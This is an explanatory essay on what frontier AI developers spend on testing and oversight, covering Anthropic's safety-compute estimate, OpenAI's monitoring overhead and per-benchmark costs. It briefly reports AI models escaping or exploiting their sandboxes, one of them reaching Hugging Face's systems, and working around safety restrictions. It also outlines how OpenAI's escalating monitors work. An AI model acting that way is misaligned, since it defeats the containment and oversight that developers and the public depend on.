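# The economics of evaluation spending in frontier AI development

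## What counts as evaluation spending?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. A developer runs large numbers of specialised chips for months to train a model and try out ideas for the next one, then runs more of them to answer customers' requests. Part of the budget goes to finding out what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers publish detailed results from this testing but rarely disclose what it costs, so it helps to decide which costs count as evaluation spending before asking whether they spend enough.

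An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run before or after release. *Oversight* means continuing checks, by people or other models, on what a model does in use. Spending on both counts as evaluation spending. *Development compute*, which companies call R&D compute, is the computing used to research, train and test models rather than to serve customers.

### One model, from training to use

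Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a report describing the model's tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, runs to more than 200 pages and shows fairly well where testing happens during development.

They start during training. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of the unfinished model at various points, and also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which is useful for seeing what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse. Every snapshot is one more thing to test, and a cheap test stops being cheap when a developer repeats it often enough. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an extreme case from open research. The Pythia project released 16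 fairly small models with 154 snapshots each, 2,464 in all, and testing every snapshot of a small model can take more computing than training it did. (At a frontier developer the ratio is far lower, because training costs so much more.)

The next kind of evaluation is the capability benchmark. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic reports results on more than thirty of them for this model, in areas including software engineering, legal work and medicine. Many of them test the model as an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it the tools and lets it act in many steps.

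Safety tests before release instead check, for example, whether the model will obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or whether it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged that it could give that kind of weapons help. Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of those policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections. Nine commit to a timetable of evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after it. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish, and comply with, a framework that covers how they assess such thresholds.

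Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. It also brought in *outside evaluators*, organisations that test a model they did not build, and gave them versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. METR, a nonprofit specialising in this work, examined how far the model could speed up AI research. Another outside evaluator caught the model exploiting a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to stay in, to read files elsewhere. Outside testing takes up the developer's staff time even when the developer pays no fee, because staff have to arrange access and check the report for secrets. Checking the report can be a large job. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

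The last stage is monitoring in use, which begins before public release because the developer's own staff use the model first. Anthropic's monitors found Mythos 5.1 working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs they checked. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, shows most clearly how the work is divided between machines and people. One system checks what agents inside the company are about to do, and it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system reads through finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 most pressing, or about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The cost of monitoring also grows differently from that of the earlier stages, because a developer can finish a set of release tests but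 has to keep monitoring for as long as the model runs, and on more text as use increases.

### The four parts of the cost

At any of these stages, the cost of an evaluation consists of designing the tasks, running the model on them, grading its output, and interpreting the result.

The cost of designing an evaluation is mostly labour. PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, grades the attempts against 8,316 criteria, and people with a good understanding of the papers had to decide on those criteria. Designers often also want a human baseline to compare scores with. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. These costs come mainly at the start, and later users of the benchmark can avoid most of them.

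The cost of running the model is mostly compute. Each PaperBench rollout uses a chip for 12 hours, and the tester also pays to use the model itself. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so careful testers run each task several times, and eight runs cost about eight times as much as one.

Grading can be a labour cost or a computing cost. If the task is to write a program, a computer can check at almost no cost whether the program passes its tests. Grading an essay or a research plan takes judgement, which can come from a *rater*, a person paid to grade, compare or correct model outputs, or from a *model judge*, an AI model that grades another model's output. A rater is a labour cost and a model judge is a computing cost, though the computing may be expensive too. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the grading bill for PaperBench more than twelve times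 higher with a large judge than with a small one. A model judge also still requires some human work, because someone has to check its grading against *ground-truth labels*, verdicts trusted as correct, which usually come from a qualified person.

Interpreting results is mostly skilled labour, and it is easy to leave out of an evaluation budget. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test looked too easy to separate strong models from one another and because the targets were simulated people. Making that judgement required knowing the test well enough to see its limits. In the original version of a benchmark of airline customer-service tasks, an agent that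 did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks, a cruder flaw that also can't be detected from the score alone.

Evaluations of the same question can have very different cost structures. Anthropic examined biological risk with both human-run and automated evaluations, and paying people makes up a far larger share of the cost of the human-run ones.

### Safety spending and evaluation spending

Public argument about these budgets usually concerns "safety spending". That overlaps with evaluation spending, but each includes a good deal that the other doesn't.

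Much evaluation serves product quality. When Anthropic reports that its new model matches or beats the previous one on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task, the result helps customers choose a model but has little to do with safety. Much safety work is research and involves no testing of a finished model. The company's page on its *Alignment* team lists "alignment training", which means developing methods and data for making models honest and harmless, separately from "evaluation and oversight". Some tests serve both product quality and safety. For example, a security team can use a measure of how well a model finds software flaws to judge what it would be buying, and the developer can use it to judge how dangerous the model would be in a criminal's hands.

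Existing accounts of computing do not separate out evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing as two separate measurements. The company estimates that safety research took about 6 per cent of its development compute in one week of July 2026. As IT之家 reports, this estimate excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the computing for safety classifiers (models that screen for dangerous requests). Some evaluation is surely included in the 6 per cent and some left out, but the figure does not show how much.

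Proposals for better accounts don't fix this, because they have a different purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish audited figures so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. Their categories are serving customers, safeguard classifiers, capabilities R&D, non-capabilities R&D and idle chips. Evaluations have no separate category and fall under the company's internal use of its models, which Larsen and Dean divide by whether the work improves capabilities. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities, which would presumably include a test that helps researchers choose the better of two training methods.

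Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, openly accept the same bias. They call the boundary fuzzy and would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the count. That approach makes sense for limiting capabilities research but doesn't help anyone measure testing. The economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also has no separate category for tests, since it divides a developer's computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Anyone who wants a figure for evaluation has to piece it together from parts of other categories.

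### The evaluation share

The *evaluation share* is a fraction:

evaluation share = spending on evaluation and oversight ÷ a stated total

A hypothetical developer spends $12 billion in a year: $3 billion on development compute, $5 billion on computing for customers, and $4 billion on staff and everything else. Those sums include $240 million for evaluation and oversight, of which $90 million is for computing to run tests, $60 million is for computing to monitor customers' use, and $90 million is for staff, raters and outside evaluators.

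| Denominator | All evaluation and oversight ($240m) | Computing for tests only ($90m) |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute ($3bn) | 8% | 3% |
| All compute ($8bn) | 3% | 1.1% |
| All expenses ($12bn) | 2% | 0.75% |

Changing only the denominator reduces the share fourfold, from 8 per cent to 2. Changing the numerator as well widens the range to more than tenfold, although every figure in the table is correct for the same company. The 8 per cent in the top row is not strictly a share of development compute, because $150 million of the $240 million isn't compute spending. The strict share is the 3 per cent beside it, which excludes staff costs.

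Each denominator has an advantage. Development compute is the pool that testing competes for most directly, since a chip that runs an evaluation could have been training a model. Compute is also comparatively easy to check from outside. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives independent estimates of all compute for five of the largest developers, covering research, training and running models. All expenses is the only total that includes people, and since design and interpretation are mostly labour, leaving people out hides much of the cost of a good evaluation. It is also the hardest total to break down. When Epoch AI split the expenses of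 three AI companies into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and the rest, it could not separate out staffing for Anthropic.

Evaluation's share can also change when the amount of testing does not. Larsen and Dean give two illustrative splits of a developer's compute, in which R&D of all kinds gets 68 per cent at full speed and 30 per cent after a deliberate slowdown. If evaluation took 2 per cent of all compute in both cases, its share of R&D compute would rise from about 3 per cent to nearly 7 per cent.

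### Who buys

Developers are the main buyers of evaluations. Governments also run tests or pay for them. The UK's AI Security Institute does so on a large scale, and Anthropic has argued for well-funded teams inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, although Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports that it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Foundations give grants to nonprofit evaluators. Universities build many of the benchmarks and run them on research budgets, for which a sweep costing tens of thousands of dollars is a large expense. These buyers often pay for the same work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests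 on overlapping models, because almost nobody publishes detailed results in a form others can reuse.

How each buyer responds to cheaper tests depends on its *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity it buys rises when the price falls by one per cent. When tests get cheaper, the buyer's total spending on testing rises if its elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

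A university group with a fixed grant will probably spend all of it whatever a rollout costs, so its elasticity is about one. A developer that runs a set list of tests to satisfy a regulator has an elasticity near zero and keeps the savings. But if the same developer has been testing only one snapshot in ten because of cost, a lower price could lead it to test them all.

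## How much do frontier developers spend on testing and oversight?

No frontier developer reports its evaluation spending as a separate figure, but two have published related estimates. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needs 20 per cent extra computing, and in September Anthropic estimated that 6 per cent of its development compute went to safety work. The estimates measure different things against different totals, so they don't show which company is more careful. Company accounts give some totals in dollars, which can be used to estimate roughly how much money Anthropic's 6 per cent could be.

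### Anthropic's 6 per cent

The estimate covers a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic released it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and Wheatley treats the release as adding detail to that plan. Compute is the main input to AI research, so a record of how a developer uses it shows what the developer is working on and how its priorities change. Anthropic expects its figures to change if a coordinated slowdown happens.

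Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its AI research compute in July. It calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out safety classifiers and any work that also improves capability. Two press accounts, by IT之家 and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, report the figure but don't list the projects it covers.

How conservative the estimate is depends on how much it leaves out. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrative splits, safeguard classifiers and non-capabilities R&D each use 4 per cent of all compute. At a company with that split, counting the classifiers would double the compute attributed to safety. Anthropic's split may be very different. The amount of joint work is even harder to estimate. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a strict rule against counting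 joint work would exclude all of that training.

The 6 per cent includes some evaluation but presumably excludes capability benchmarks. If a third of the safety compute went on tests, safety evaluations would use 2 per cent of development compute. Capability benchmarks would add to that, by an amount that can't be estimated from the 6 per cent figure.

A single week is also a short sample. Large training runs start and stop, and testing is concentrated before a release, so a week in the middle of a large run could look quite different from the week before a release.

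Anthropic published another figure alongside this one, 12 per cent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research, meaning the part of Anthropic's AI research that its own models carry out, took about 12 per cent of all the company's development compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety spending. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12 per cent of the compute used in AI-driven research. That would be twice safety's share of compute in Anthropic's research overall, which would be good news for anyone who hopes that automating research will help safety keep up.

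Arithmetic alone can't settle which version is correct. IT之家's version is possible as long as AI-driven research used no more than half of the development compute, because 12 per cent of a larger share would exceed the 6 per cent that safety received in total. The EconoTimes version fits the article's account of why Anthropic tracks compute. One use the company discussed was limiting the share available to AI research agents, which requires measuring how much they currently use. Neither outlet quotes Anthropic's own sentence. Both versions give the same 6 per cent estimate for safety work, so the rest of this section uses only that number.

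Anthropic argues against reading much into the share because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so a share of compute doesn't represent the company's whole effort. This is a fair point. A researcher who spends a month reading model transcripts draws a month's salary but uses almost no chip time, so a company could put a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report 6 per cent of compute. But the share could be just as low because safety researchers asked for more chips and didn't get them. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know how many requests for computing the company refused.

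The company describes these measurements as a prototype and says that comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have nearly the same access as its internal risk assessment staff and would monitor the figures among other duties. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, goes further and calls for regular reports from every frontier company, verified by outside auditors.

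### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and got into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, the company concluded from internal tests that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company changed in response and estimates what the monitoring costs.

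The company had previously concentrated its monitoring on frontier models used by its own staff and on its frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, they require monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

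The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity on every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. When a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the case escalates. They check the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

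OpenAI's safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 per cent "of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting the model in training. The figure is therefore not a share of OpenAI's total compute or its development compute. It isn't even a share of all the compute in a monitored training run, because reinforcement learning uses inference for the model's attempts at tasks and further compute to update the model. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) could mislead someone who reads only the headline, though the article limits the figure to what the system covers. Monitoring adds about 20 units of compute to every 100 units of monitored inference, so it makes up about 17 per cent of the combined total.

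This can't be converted into a share of development compute because OpenAI doesn't say how much of that compute is monitored inference. The share could be large for the hypothetical developer with $3 billion of development compute and $90 million of test computing. If $1 billion of the $3 billion paid for inference that OpenAI's rules would cover, monitoring at 20 per cent would cost $200 million, more than twice as much as the tests. If the developer found that money within the same $3 billion, its combined spending on tests and monitoring would be $290 million, raising their share of development compute from 3 per cent to nearly 10.

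OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially from one workload to another, as would be expected of a system in which detectors are always on and trigger investigations when they flag something. In an invented example, if the detectors cost 2 per cent of the inference they monitor, and an investigation costs twice as much as the activity it examines, the overhead is 20 per cent when the detectors escalate 9 per cent of the activity and 4 per cent when they escalate 1 per cent. Oversight would therefore cost more when a model behaves suspiciously or a detector raises too many false alarms. OpenAI could reduce the cost by improving the model or the detectors, but also by making the detectors less sensitive.

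Constantin reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring. Much of the monitored work is internal, so OpenAI pays for monitoring it from the development budget, where it competes with training for funds.

The 20 per cent also omits the cost of delay, which was possibly larger. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. A significant number of other jobs using Astra had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work moved first. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. A developer that stops to improve its oversight while a rival continues may lose far more than the computing costs, and no measure of the evaluation share would include that loss.

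### The 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023

Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to dedicate the same percentage, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to this problem over four years.

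The last few words tied the promise to OpenAI's stock of compute in mid-2023, and frontier developers have been adding chips very fast. If a company sets aside a fifth of its current compute and its total then grows tenfold, the amount set aside will be 2 per cent of the new total.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the share of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. This is the best-documented case of safety work getting a small share of compute because the developer refused requests, rather than because researchers asked for little.

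That August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The new pledge was more demanding in one respect, because it no longer covered only the computing resources OpenAI had secured by 2023. But the resources no longer had to go to one research problem. They could also go to release tests, classifiers and the monitoring of customers' use, most of which OpenAI would have paid for without any pledge. The company could therefore get much closer to 20 per cent without giving alignment researchers any more chips, and neither version of the pledge specified how to calculate the share.

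The 2026 monitoring system would presumably count towards the reworded pledge, but it would have counted little towards the original, which was about research.

### What the shares come to in dollars

Anthropic's 2026 filing for a share offering reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year and spending of $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. If safety work, as Anthropic counts it, took the same 6 per cent of development compute throughout the half-year as it did in July, that computing cost less than about $0.54 billion. This upper limit is 6 per cent of the full $8.945 billion, which paid for serving customers as well as development.

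This ceiling holds only if the compute line in the accounts includes all development compute, and it may not. R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's R&D spending in the same half-year at $9.74 billion, more than the entire compute line. The company may therefore book training compute under R&D and only the remaining compute under the compute line.

Earlier figures make that unlikely. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. Epoch AI estimates that running models for customers cost Anthropic $2.7 billion in all of 2025. If both are right, the compute line must include a lot of development compute. The totals are also reasonably consistent. Epoch AI's estimates for research and for customers add up to $6.8 billion for the year, which would leave about $2.4 billion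 for the last quarter, a plausible amount for a company growing this quickly. Most likely, the R&D total overlaps with the compute line and also includes salaries. In the worst case, with no overlap and development compute split across both lines, the ceiling would double to about $1.1 billion.

To get an estimate rather than a ceiling, we can apply Epoch AI's figures for 2025, when research and training took 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending, to the first half of 2026. That gives $5.4 billion for development compute and about $320 million for safety work. Even this estimate is probably somewhat high, because customers are probably using a larger share of the chips than they did in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about two-thirds of its compute spending that year, but Sacra puts it at 2.08 times compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Higher prices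 or more efficient models may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

The week that Anthropic measured, the only one for which there is direct evidence, falls in the third quarter. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure spending at $9.863 billion for that quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. That is about $750 million a week, and 6 per cent of it gives a ceiling of about $45 million for the measured week, again before subtracting what went to customers.

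That dollar figure is an unreliable measure of how much safety work Anthropic did. The company blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. When chips cost more to rent, the figure rises even if the amount of testing stays the same. The conversion also treats all computing as equally expensive, but safety work could have been running on older, cheaper chips or on newer, more expensive ones.

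None of these sums includes staff costs. Epoch AI's breakdown gives an idea of how much that leaves out. It covers Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three developers with enough public data.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| All expenses | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
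| R&D compute | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Compute for customers | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), including other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | in the line above | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |

The figures in the Chinese columns are more reliable because both companies sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI based its Anthropic estimates on reports in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, about projections that Anthropic called optimistic. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses, took the reported cost of training models as R&D compute, and derived the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent. It attributed the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and other costs. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat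 speculative", and an error in any of the inputs carries through to the $2.9 billion.

The remainder is still large enough to matter. Six per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 would be $246 million, or 2.5 per cent of all its expenses. If a tenth of the $2.9 billion went to people who design tests, grade outputs and study the results, their labour would cost $290 million, more than the compute. The tenth is a guess, but a much smaller fraction would still make any figure based on compute alone seriously misleading.

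The table also suggests that the same share of R&D compute would buy very different amounts of testing at different developers. Six per cent is $8.5 million at MiniMax for nine months and $11 million at Z.ai for six. Many tests cost roughly the same whoever runs them, because the tasks and the number of attempts don't depend on the size of the company. Evaluations using $10 million of compute would take 7 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute over those nine months, and about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's for the year. A small developer can therefore spend a higher share than a large one and still test less.

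OpenAI's total costs are available, but without much of a breakdown. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays figures from the company's audited 2025 statement, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. If those payments were all for computing, OpenAI's computing bill from Microsoft was something like $17 billion. For every tenth of that bill spent on inference under the new monitoring rules, the 20 per cent overhead would come to about $340 million a year. That is more than the estimate for half a year of Anthropic's safety computing, but the tenth is arbitrary, and OpenAI's spending is surely higher in 2026 than it was in 2025.

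### Counting people and papers

Because company accounts disclose so little about this spending, outsiders have looked for other signs of effort, such as the number of staff who work on safety. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of future, more general AI systems, and that departures had cut the number to around 16. Headcounts can reveal a sudden change inside one company, and they capture labour that compute figures miss.

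Headcount is of limited use for measuring how much developers spend on testing and oversight, because job titles don't reliably show who works on evaluation. An engineer who builds benchmarking software may sit in a product team, and a member of the safety team may spend the year on training methods. Raters are often contractors and don't appear on the staff list. Reorganisations can also distort the count. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, some of its members moved to other groups, so counting staff by team would have shown a bigger fall than counting them by the work they did.

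Published research is easier to count. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of the AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. That figure covers the whole field, in which universities write most of the papers, and it predates most of the spending discussed here. Counting only one company's papers introduces a different bias, because a developer has commercial reasons to keep its capability research secret and reputational reasons to publish its safety work. If a company completes 100 capability projects and 20 safety projects in a year, and publishes 10 of the capability projects and 15 of the safety projects, safety makes up 60 per cent of its papers but 17 per cent of its projects. Neither the field-wide count nor a company count includes much routine testing, because most of it is reported in system cards or internal memos.

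The last option is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sends developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index and grades them using their answers and public documents. In the summer 2025 edition, three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. The index helps identify developers that do almost no such testing, but it doesn't show whether a company spends $5 million or $500 million on it.

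## What does an evaluation cost?

One pass of a frontier model through a benchmark can cost three dollars or ten thousand. Most of the difference comes from a multiplication:

cost of one pass = tasks × attempts per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + machine time + grading

Providers charge several times more per token for output (the text a model generates) than for input (the text it is given). Token prices keep falling, so dollar figures go out of date, but the structure of the bill stays the same.

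### Questions, agents and training runs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, list GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices a question with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output costs a little over half a cent. An agent costs far more, because at every step the model reads the whole record of the task so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, half of which the model wrote. The input adds up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, even though the record never gets longer than 100,000. The task costs about $3.70. An agent that takes twice as many steps reads about four times as much. (Providers give discounts for text that a model has just read, which softens the effect.)

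Measured prices show a similar gap. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) priced 23 benchmarks for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An item from a question-and-answer benchmark cost between $0.004 and $0.12, and an agent task cost between $0.38 and $1.89. Tests in which the agent trains models are even more expensive, because the tester also has to rent chips for the training.

| Benchmark | One task | Tasks | Cost per task | Cost of one pass |
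|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow written instructions | 541 | $0.006 | $3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | 500 | $1.19 | $595 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter a machine-learning competition | 75 | $73 | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a research paper | 20 | $475 | $9,500 |

The first two rows use Song and colleagues' prices. The last two come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* and involve older OpenAI models with high token prices, so the comparison is rough. But chip time alone costs $36 per MLE-Bench competition, 30 times the whole cost of a bug fix. PaperBench, by contrast, is expensive mainly because of the agent's own tokens, which account for about $400 of the $475 per paper.

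A training test with few tasks can still be cheap overall. One pass through RE-Bench, which has seven tasks, costs between $140 and $840 in chip time. The Well, a collection of physics simulations for testing scientific models, is at the other extreme. Testing one new design on it requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each, which cost about $2,400 in total. None of that money is spent on tokens, so lower token prices won't reduce the cost.

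### Two public bills

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, runs many models through the same agent benchmarks and publishes what each run cost. The first round covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 rollouts, or about $1.84 each.

Costs varied widely around that average. Running the cheapest benchmark once cost $13 on average, while running Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, cost more than $450. The most expensive model cost 150 times as much per input token as the cheapest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later reported from HAL's records that an agent's attempt at a single software bug had cost between $0.08 and $32. Running a typical agent on all the HAL benchmarks in the study would cost about $800. Adding up the most expensive run on each of the seven benchmarks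 with cost data gives more than $7,600, which is probably a better guide for anyone testing the newest models.

Some of the spread comes from the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of two runs on Online Mind2Web that cost $171 and $1,577 but scored only two percentage points apart. The runs also used different models, so the ninefold gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected prices for three recent models with the same scaffold. A pass through GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5, so the choice of model can produce a tenfold gap by itself. Scaffolds also seem to matter a lot. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold, and attributes the spread to scaffolds.

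More expensive runs were often no more accurate. On GAIA, one HAL agent cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5 per cent of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 per cent right.

The other detailed account, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and comes from a project led from Meta. It tested whether nine models could prove 341 results from advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, with a limit of $200 per task. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, and 61.8 per cent of that was spent on failed runs.

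A failed run cost $57 on average and a successful one $28. This is expected, because an agent stops when it finds a proof and otherwise continues until it gives up or runs out of money. If an agent gave up before spending a tenth of its budget, the software normally told it to keep trying. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost nearly $30,000. That money was wasted if the aim is only to rank the models, but a long series of well-funded failures is the evidence that no model can do a dangerous task, and it is more expensive to collect than a success.

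### A small budget can hide an ability

Testers could save a lot of money by stopping agents sooner, but they would then sometimes record a failure when the model had only run out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in one of the institute's hacking suites only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a harder exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

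AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. AISI had previously relied on the lower limit to track progress, but the trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper with the higher one. A policymaker who saw only the cheaper test would have underestimated both the models' hacking ability and how fast it was growing.

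The extra tokens are expensive. AISI's suite has 71 tasks, and the testers attempt each one five times. At an invented average price of $1 per million tokens, a pass through the suite could cost at most about $890 at the lower token limit and $17,750 at the higher one.

Evaluations also need larger budgets as models improve. AISI finds that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. It had earlier estimated that models' time horizons in hacking double every 4.7 months. If both patterns hold, a test that keeps up with the hardest tasks a model can do needs three to six times as many tokens each year. Token prices would have to fall by the same factor each year to keep the cost level.

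Larger budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), the paper behind much of AISI's account, reports what happened when limits were raised well above those that testers usually set. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. They rose by 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software benchmarks, and by 0.3 on HealthBench. The small software gains are consistent with AISI's statement that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25 per cent. Testers already allow up to 7 million tokens on one of the two software benchmarks and 16 million on the other, so most of the gain comes within the usual budget.

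I would not rely on the exact sizes of these gains. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 12 points is little more than one extra problem. The agents could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

Kapoor and colleagues found that in 21 of 36 comparisons, a model on a higher reasoning setting did no better than the same model on a lower one. This seems to conflict with AISI's results, but a reasoning setting controls how much the model thinks before each step, while AISI's limits control how long it can keep working, trying things and correcting its mistakes. Spending on longer runs helps most where the agent can check its own work, as with code and mathematics.

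A tight limit can change rankings as well as scores. In AutoformBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 79 problems when it first filled its context window, the amount of text a model can hold at once. At that point it was tied with Kimi K3 for last place. The software then summarised the work and let DeepSeek continue, and it finished with 180 problems solved, one fewer than Claude Fable 5. Its whole run cost about $4,000.

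### Running the test again

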